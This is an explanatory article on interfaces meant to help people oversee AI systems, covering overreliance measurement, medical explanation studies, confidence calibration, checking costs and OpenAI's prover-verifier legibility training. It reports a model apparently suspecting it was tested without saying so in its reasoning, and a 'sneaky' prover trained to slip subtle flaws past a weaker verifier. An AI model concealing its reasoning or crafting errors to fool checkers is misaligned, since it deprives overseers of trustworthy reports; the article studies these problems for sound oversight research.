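# Human-machine interfaces for making AI understandable and safer to use

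## What these tools are meant to do and how their effect is measured

A human-machine interface is whatever carries information and commands between a person and a machine. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *human-machine interface* as the hardware or software through which an operator interacts with a controller. Its examples range from a panel of buttons and indicator lights to an industrial PC with a colour display. *Human Machine Interfaces*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, also covers keyboards, touchscreens, voice input and hospital monitors. It links the design of an interface to whether the operator can understand the machine's state and act on it accurately and quickly. Investigators held poor interface design at least partly responsible for the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island.

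The interface to an AI system may be a chat window, a written explanation beside an answer, a log of what a program did overnight, or a prompt to allow or refuse an action. A few people propose brain implants. Developers and researchers offer many of these as safety measures, and some laws now require them. The reasoning is that people who can see what a system is doing will catch its mistakes.

### Why people cannot read the reasons off directly

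Most of these systems are built around a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model learns to do this from examples rather than by following rules that people write. During training, an algorithm runs the model on an enormous body of text and adjusts the strengths of the connections between its units when it predicts badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, the resulting network has billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

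A language model converts a typed question into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer until it produces words. The intermediate lists are called activations, and each encodes what the network is processing at one point. An engineer with access to the model can print every activation, but the printout explains very little because the network spreads each piece of information across many units.

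When asked for its reasons, a model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches what led to the answer. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps, but the steps can leave things out. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a paper by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes safety tests in which a translation of a model's activations into text suggested that the model suspected it was being tested, although its written reasoning never mentioned this.

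Faithfulness is whether an explanation describes what actually produced the output, regardless of how convincing it sounds. Legibility is how easily a given person can follow and check what the system said or did. A fluent but invented reason is legible without being faithful. A full printout of the system's activations is faithful, but almost nobody could follow or check it.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or using a browser. It is typically a language model plus software that gives it tools and a memory. An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's, because a chatbot's bad answer usually has no effect until a person acts on it, while an agent may delete files before anybody looks.

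### The safety claim, link by link

Been Kim, then a research scientist at Google Brain, made this claim early on, in a 2019 Quanta Magazine interview, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*. She distinguished the scientific study of neural networks from a more practical aim: "Can we understand a tool enough so that we can safely use it?" She gave the example of a chainsaw. She does not fully understand how one works, but the manual lists what to be careful of, so she would rather use the chainsaw than spend five hours with a handsaw.

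She also said that interpretability should show people when a system is not safe to use, rather than try to build trust, because people are easy to fool into trusting things. Her example was a model for detecting cancer in images of cell specimens. Doctors might notice that it gives positive results for many images with a bluish colour artefact, test whether the colour affects its output, and so find a flaw.

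Kim's standard asks for much less than full understanding. But "safely use it" is a claim about what a person ends up doing, and a good deal has to go right between the display and the deed. Suppose the cancer model has just flagged a healthy specimen because of the blue tint. For an explanation to prevent harm, five conditions have to hold:

1. The display is faithful. Colour drove the verdict, and the display shows that.
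2. The person understands it. The doctor grasps that the model reacted to the tint, and that the tint is no sign of disease.
3. It changes the decision. The doctor was going to accept the verdict and now does not.
4. It changes the decision in the right direction. The doctor rejects this false alarm without also starting to reject true ones.
5. The person can still act in time. Nobody has operated yet.

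The tool averts a given error only if all five of these conditions hold. The chance of that is the product of five probabilities, each the chance that one condition holds given that the earlier ones did. If each probability is 90%, the tool averts about 59% of the errors that people would otherwise have let through. If any is zero, it averts none. Improving a condition that usually holds does little good when another rarely does. For example, if four conditions each hold 90% of the time but people act on the display only 20% of the time, the tool averts 13% of these errors, and making the display perfectly faithful would raise that to just under 15%.

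An unfaithful display can still help by accident, for instance by making someone stop and look again. The benefit then comes from the pause, and a plain request to double-check might have worked just as well.

None of these links can be taken for granted. Anthropic concedes that its translation method can produce wrong translations, which sometimes include details that appear nowhere in the conversation. Readers can easily catch those details by checking the original text, but a false statement about the model's internal reasoning is harder to check. Anthropic's older tools had more trouble with the second link, because trained researchers had to interpret their complex outputs carefully. Kim made a similar complaint about methods that explain an image classifier pixel by pixel, since people describe an image by saying there is a dog with puffy hair, not by giving the colour values of pixels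 100 to 200.

The third link is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. This matters for interface design because checking an explanation also takes effort, and users may skip a display that takes two minutes to read when they can press a button in one second.

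The last link requires more than a stop button. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether overseers (the people assigned to notice and correct a system's errors) have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene from whether an intervention is feasible at that moment. In this framework, feasibility depends on how often the system needs intervention, how much time and attention each intervention takes, and the consequences of a delayed or mistaken one. Intervening is hardest with agents, because they act on their own and leave people less opportunity to step in before a failure does damage.

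Philosophical work on oversight has produced a similar list. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four requirements for an effective overseer, each necessary and together sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the system and the situation, covers roughly the first two links, and causal power covers the fifth. Self-control and fitting intentions concern the overseer, and an interface has less influence over them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad or conflicting intentions from overseeing badly, but suggests that a motivating job makes good intentions more likely.

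### Overreliance, underreliance and a misleading 82%

The fourth link is the easiest to miss, because a tool can change many decisions and please its users without making them better at catching errors. Detecting this takes two separate measurements. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that users accept, and underreliance is the share of its right outputs that they reject. Overreliance measures outcomes, so it doesn't require automation bias. An overseer who checks everything but lacks the knowledge to spot an error also overrelies.

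For example, people might decide 100 yes/no cases while seeing the AI's answers, first without an explanation tool and then with one. The AI is right in 80 of the cases.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 17 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 82 | 82 |
| Underreliance | 5% | 1.25% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 85% |

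In a yes/no case, rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, so people are correct in 76 + 6 = 82 cases without the tool and 79 + 3 = 82 with it. The tool led people to accept 96 answers instead of 90, but their accuracy stayed the same because three of the six extra answers were right and three were wrong. Researchers who reported only accuracy would conclude that the tool made no difference.

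They cancel only if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times the damage of rejecting a right one, as it might when the answer is a drug dose, the total damage rises from 144 units to 171. Accuracy also becomes a worse measure of oversight as the AI improves. If the AI is right 98 times in 100, a person who accepts every answer without reading it is 98% accurate but catches no errors.

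Researchers have only partly fixed this problem. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance against the correctness of the AI's advice. Sixteen reported accuracy, thirteen reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. These are among the field's more careful experiments, because the review excluded those that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switches to its answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies measure neither overreliance nor underreliance, only whether a person and AI together outperform the person alone. Participants in many experiments also report how much they trust the system, but Raees and Papangelis point out that this does not show whether they trusted the right answers.

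Researchers calculate overreliance with different denominators, so the same decisions can produce very different rates. In the earlier example, people using the tool accepted 17 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, a rate of 85%. Suppose that in 12 of those 17 cases they had already reached the same wrong answer on their own. Ten of the 22 experiments follow an approach that excludes such cases because the advice changed nothing. That leaves eight cases in which the person started out right and the AI was wrong, and the AI misled the person in five of them, or 62.5%. If the person started out right in 60 of all 100 cases, dividing the same five by 60 gives a rate of about 8%.

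The low figures in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, should be reported with their denominators. Teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help them, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The second figure is not a share of the AI's wrong answers, and the rate at which teams gave up a correct answer rose above 10% when the study's two AI systems agreed on a wrong one. The narrower denominators make sense for isolating the effect of advice, but counting all of the AI's wrong answers is better for judging safety, since an error that the person and the AI share still goes through.

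### What pooled experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known attempt to combine the evidence on people working with AI, but it is now partly out of date. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most research on today's generative systems. Each experiment had to report scores for people alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same task. The paper expresses differences between scores as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

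On the measures the researchers chose, combinations of people and AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07). The losses came from decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options (g = -0.27). On tasks that involved creating something, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not clearly different from zero.

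The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = -0.54). In one study, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and the pair 69%. In the same study, people scored 81% at classifying images of birds, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI. If they are right, oversight will become harder as AI systems improve, because overseers will more often be worse at the task than the AI.

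The original analysis found that explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, and suggested that researchers put less effort into them. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same studies and disputed that interpretation. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials with no practice, and participants never learned whether an answer had been correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any condition with such feedback. When people got explanations without feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = -0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.3, but it rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from -0.18 to 0.48. No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so other differences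 between the studies could account for the gap. Still, it is plausible that feedback helps, because people need to see outcomes to learn how much to rely on an explanation.

The newest synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for and screened the studies and extracted the data, and the authors and a model from a different developer carried out small audits. The October 2026 run holds 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and shows the same pattern as before. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = -0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to -0.20 without the outliers. Giving the person and the AI different sub-tasks was associated with better results on both comparisons.

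This time, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone. The authors call the analysis exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Overreliance could also produce such a gain. These syntheses pool overall performance, which cannot separate overreliance from underreliance. If the AI is right 80 times in 100 and the person alone 60 times, a tool that persuaded the person to accept every AI answer would raise the score by 20 points, with an overreliance of 100%.

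## Explanations, confidence and sources shown beside an answer

Several experiments in medicine and with chatbots come closer to separating overreliance from underreliance, because the researchers knew which AI answers were wrong. Participants saw an AI answer alongside a heat map, a written rationale, a statement of confidence or a few source links, any of which might help them judge it.

### Heat maps over medical images

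A heat map overlays colour on a medical image to mark the areas that most influenced an AI's diagnosis. Many diagnostic AIs are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter responds to one visual pattern, and the network records the strength of that response at each position in a coarse grid. It then uses the final grids to calculate a score for each disease.

Grad-CAM, a common way of making heat maps, works backwards from a score. For each filter, software calculates how much the pneumonia score would rise if the filter responded slightly more strongly, averaged over all positions. That gives the filter's weight, w. If A is the filter's response at some position, the heat there is:

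heat = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + ...)

Suppose only two filters matter, with weights of 0.5 and -0.2. Over a patch of the left lung their responses are 3 and 2, so the heat is 1.5 - 0.4 = 1.1. Over the shoulder their responses are 0 and 4, so the heat is -0.8. The software sets negative values to zero, stretches the grid of heat values to the size of the X-ray and colours it in. Other methods hide parts of the image and measure how the score changes, or calculate how sensitive the score is to individual pixels.

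The overlay lets a doctor check whether a verdict came from a relevant part of the image, which is why *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a radiography study, uses its maps. But a heat map shows only a location, so when a patch over the heart is bright, the doctor has to guess whether the network reacted to, say, an enlarged heart or a pacemaker. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a systematic review, adds that heat maps can be unstable and can depend on how the image was prepared. They may also mark regions that correlate with a disease in the training data but aren't evidence of it. In that case the map may be accurate and the model at fault, which is when a heat map should be most useful.

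*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) compared showing an AI's ratings with and without heat maps. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. They judged separately whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Everyone judged two cases without AI and then six with the AI's ratings. The researchers randomly assigned 226 people to see heat maps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

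Some of the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account from the University of Michigan, where the researchers worked, Malcom and Smith report that one biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

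Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The Hospitalist, a trade publication, reported the changes from that baseline in each arm:

| | Ratings alone | Ratings and heat maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard AI | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased AI | 61.7% (-11.3 points) | 63.9% (-9.1 points) |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased AI, which was not a significant improvement. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have.

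Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these heat maps obvious, because the model was focusing entirely on areas unrelated to the illness, and had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on it. The heat maps showed the right problem, but clinicians failed to understand it or act on it. A clinician had to see that the patch was in the wrong place, know that it marked what had driven the rating, and conclude that the rating was worthless for this patient. Six AI-assisted cases also gave people little chance to learn that a model was unreliable. The participants were younger than average and answered a web survey, and specialists who read more X-rays might have done better.

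Newer results on heat maps are no more encouraging. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heat map added, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

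Doctors' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it affects their decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. The AI's suggestions influenced their choices, but also showing which patient details had most affected its suggestions did not increase that influence. How useful the doctors said the explanations were was unrelated to whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions.

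### Written explanations in recent clinical trials

Language models explain a diagnosis in prose, which should be easier to understand than a coloured patch. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and every radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with its errors left in. The output came in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

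Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Neither the plain diagnosis nor the list gave a significant benefit over working without AI. The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors.

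The study's own breakdown of the results gives little support to that conclusion. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the plain version 30.6%. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step reasoning contained errors (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%), so they probably weren't inspecting the steps closely. The model also got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 in the plain format. When the researchers compared only the cases on which all the formats were right or all were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's errors, the step-by-step group still did better than the plain-format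 group.

The reasoning may therefore have helped radiologists accept correct diagnoses without much changing their overreliance, but each of these two formats included only four or five wrong diagnoses, too few to be sure. Overreliance looks worse with the five-item list. Radiologists followed its top suggestion 63.3% of the time when the suggestion was wrong but its explanation was correct, and 80.0% of the time when both were wrong.

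Other trials planted errors in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one run in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They could choose to consult ChatGPT on six fictitious patients, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians assigned to receive suggestions with serious errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions. The result shows overreliance among people who had been warned, but it cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the wrong advice.

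*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 111 medical students that included a group without explanations. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it.

Expertise seems to help people resist wrong AI advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when a language model explained a correct diagnosis and fell by about 21% when it explained an incorrect one. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. If the laypeople's figures are percentage points, laypeople gain on average as long as the AI is right more than about 62% of the time, even though the explanations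 make its errors harder to catch. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports the same contrast between clinicians and non-experts in diagnosing skin diseases. But the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues and the physicians in Pakistan were also professionals, so being a medical professional does not reliably protect someone from AI errors.

### How confident readers become

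An obvious remedy is to show people how likely the AI is to be wrong. On a multiple-choice question, for example, a language model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D as the next piece of text, and software can read these probabilities. They track the model's accuracy fairly well, but an ordinary chat window shows only the text of the answer.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches the reader in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants saw questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities.

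Calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The researchers grouped answers by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a reader gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 36 of them (60%) are right. The reader gives another 40 answers a 50% chance, and half of those are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

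Readers did badly on both discrimination and calibration. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.589 and 0.602 on discrimination, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.746 and 0.781. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the model's accuracy. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, readers' calibration error was about 0.29, and those who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a subject did no better.

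In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while the shortest version was a single sentence with no reasons. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence.

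Wording also had a strong effect, and a more useful one. Readers were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". To simulate an interface that reports the model's confidence accurately, the researchers then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability. With these responses, readers' confidence was closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

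Their answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, however, because most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. Across these experiments they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. The experiments did not let participants ask an expert or put off the decision, as someone who learns that an answer is doubtful could otherwise do. The models (GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are also several generations old, so the size of the gaps may have changed. The preference for longer explanations is less likely to have gone away, because it is a trait of readers.

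### Explanations, links and contradictions in chatbot answers

Sunnie Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, report a chatbot experiment that examines right and wrong answers separately. Each of 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI that the researchers called Theta answered each question too, and half of its answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither.

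| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers appeared without explanations or links, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. The changes caused by adding explanations or links are therefore more informative than the overall acceptance rates. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Links raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0. When people already had links, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to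 76.9%.

Which display leads to the most correct decisions depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, those who saw only an explanation would decide correctly about 72% of the time, and those who saw only links about 69%. However, people with the explanation would reject only 17% of the wrong answers, compared with 32% for people with links.

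Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked were right more often than those who saw links but did not click (37.0% against 24.2%), though they were still wrong most of the time. The links may not explain the whole difference, because the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

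Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

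How much links help depends heavily on the sources they lead to. Kim and colleagues found that the sources in their study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even beside a wrong answer, so a reader who clicked could discover the conflict. A system that looks up documents and bases its answer on them may instead cite passages that seem to fit its mistake. Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied such a system for dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. After answering each question, they saw the system's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own.

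Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. When only the system was right, physicians switched to its answer in 76.9% of cases where at least one passage seemed to support it, and in 34.0% where none did. When only the physician was right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where no passage seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where one did.

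The physicians had good reason to take support as a good sign, since the system was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters saw a supportive passage and on 65.8% of the others. But relying on support misled them when the system was wrong. The numbers are small, and because the study recorded perceived support without varying it, some of the wrong answers may have been more plausible regardless of their citations. The experiment also had no group that saw answers without citations. However, Chanda and colleagues cite earlier research in which citations raised readers' trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were randomly selected.

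### Why explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike

A good explanation is evidence for an answer only if right answers come with good explanations more often than wrong ones do. In terms of odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of an explanation this good if the answer is right ÷ chance of one this good if it is wrong)

Suppose a reader thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right, then sees an explanation for it. If explanations that good are twice as common for right answers as for wrong ones, the reader should raise the estimate to 82%. If they are equally common for both, the estimate should stay at 70%, however impressive the explanation is.

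The explanations in the study by Kim and colleagues were close to this second case, as far as readers could tell. When there were no links, participants rated the justification at 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. Language models are good at producing a plausible argument for any answer they have just given. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that one reason is that once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation is text that agrees with it. They suspect that the common practice of training models on people's preferences between responses also contributes, since people tend to prefer long and detailed ones.

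Readers treat the presence of reasons as a good sign in itself. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI when it gave no explanation, and one complained that single-sentence answers felt incomplete. If people accept an answer once their confidence in it passes some threshold, then anything that raises their confidence in every answer will lead them to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. This reduces underreliance but increases overreliance, even if people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from AI, cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

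### When checking is cheaper than trusting

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) give the best defense of explanations in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people often overrely on AI because they decide that checking its answer isn't worth the effort. In earlier experiments, checking the explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task itself. Someone who has to read a passage to verify an explanation of it might as well answer the question alone, or just trust the AI.

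A simple inequality captures the argument. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, d the chance that a check would catch the error, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when:

p × d × L > c

Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check catches 90% of its errors, and each mistake costs 50 cents. Checking an answer then saves 9 cents on average. A person who would pay 15 cents to avoid the effort of checking will trust the AI, but a display that reduces that amount to 5 cents makes checking the better choice. An explanation can also discourage checking if it merely persuades the person that the AI is wrong only 5% of the time. Checking then seems to save just over 2 cents, less than the 5 cents they would pay to avoid even the easier check.

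Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits connected to the start, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's chosen exit, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference to overreliance in 10-by-10 and 25-by-25 mazes, but reduced it in 50-by-50 mazes, which are tedious to solve by eye. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the 25-by-25 mazes, so the results only partly supported their theory.

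The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlighted route with written directions, such as "left, up, right, up". These contain the same information, but a reader has to trace them through the maze one step at a time. People who got written directions accepted more wrong answers than people who got the highlighted route, and did no better than those who got no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the researchers made the explanation easier to use by turning the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to 0%, although only 15 people saw this version.

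In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In another experiment, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

Designers can also make it less convenient to trust the AI, for example by making people wait before they see its explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss earlier research in which such interventions reduced overreliance. But they also made people less likely to accept the AI's correct answers, and people did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

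The effort argument fits much of the evidence from chatbots. Comparing conflicting figures such as 213 million and 430 million takes a few seconds, and people who saw such contradictions accepted fewer wrong answers. Most people in the same experiment never clicked on a source, which is unsurprising because those who did spent an average of 2.11 minutes on the question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who didn't.

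However, making an answer easy to check is not enough. The dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues had to read the cited passages, and software had already highlighted the relevant sentences. They still switched from right answers to wrong ones in 15 of the 23 cases where a passage seemed to support the system's mistake. Anyone who sees a route pass through a wall knows the route is wrong, but telling whether a passage about the right disease and drug establishes the answer or only appears to support it takes medical knowledge that highlighting cannot supply. In the inequality, the display had lowered c, but d was still low.

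Chanda and colleagues propose testing interfaces that show whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject, and that warn the user when the system's search found little. Such an interface would have to do much of the verification itself. The blue route in the maze experiment has the same limitation, since software that can detect a crossed wall could reject the answer without a person looking at it. Most medical and factual questions have no automatic test of that kind, so a reader depends on how easy it is to spot mistakes in the answer, and developers can try to train a model to write answers that make this easier.

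## Training a model to write answers that people can check

The displays in the previous section put something beside the AI's answer without changing the answer. Developers can instead train the model to write answers in which mistakes are easier to see. They do this with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts a task many times and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make it more likely to produce text like the high-scoring attempts.

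What a model learns to write depends on which answers its training rewards. For a maths problem with a known solution, the simplest rule checks only the final answer, so a clear solution earns no more than an incomprehensible one with the same answer. A rule based on people's approval rewards answers that look right. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI instead rewarded correct solutions that a much weaker model could recognise as correct.

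### When only the final answer counts

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model with the simplest rule, rewarding only correct final answers. They used grade-school word problems and a model from the GPT-4 family that was already trained on many human-written derivations. Its accuracy rose a great deal, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

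To find out how this affected checking, the researchers collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. Each judge saw a balance of right and wrong solutions, received no feedback and worked for at most four hours, which limited learning and fatigue. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the work, reports that the judges made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on those of less trained models. They also took longer. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where human checking is most useful.

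### The prover-verifier game

The alternative adapts a 2021 idea called a prover-verifier game. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and another, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be right. In the main experiments, the verifier had roughly a thousandth of the prover's training compute, so it could stand in for a person checking the work of a more capable system.

The game is designed to achieve two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those from a prover trained to get wrong solutions accepted. Neural networks achieve neither perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for approximations.

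Each round starts with the verifier. The researchers collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong. They know the true answers, so they can label every solution. The verifier gives each solution a score, V, and training raises the probability that it ranks a right solution above a wrong one for the same problem:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(V of the right solution − V of the wrong one))

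If the right solution scores 3 and the wrong one 2, the probability is 73%. Training pushes the scores further apart.

Then comes the prover's turn, on a separate half of the problems. For each problem, an instruction assigns the prover one of two roles at random. The helpful role calls for a correct solution. The sneaky role calls for a subtle flaw that changes the answer. One network plays both roles. It writes a batch of solutions, the verifier scores them, and the software subtracts the batch's average score from each. The reward rules are:

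- A solution that scores at or below the average earns −1.
- A solution that scores above the average earns its margin over the average if it fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky), and loses that margin if it doesn't.

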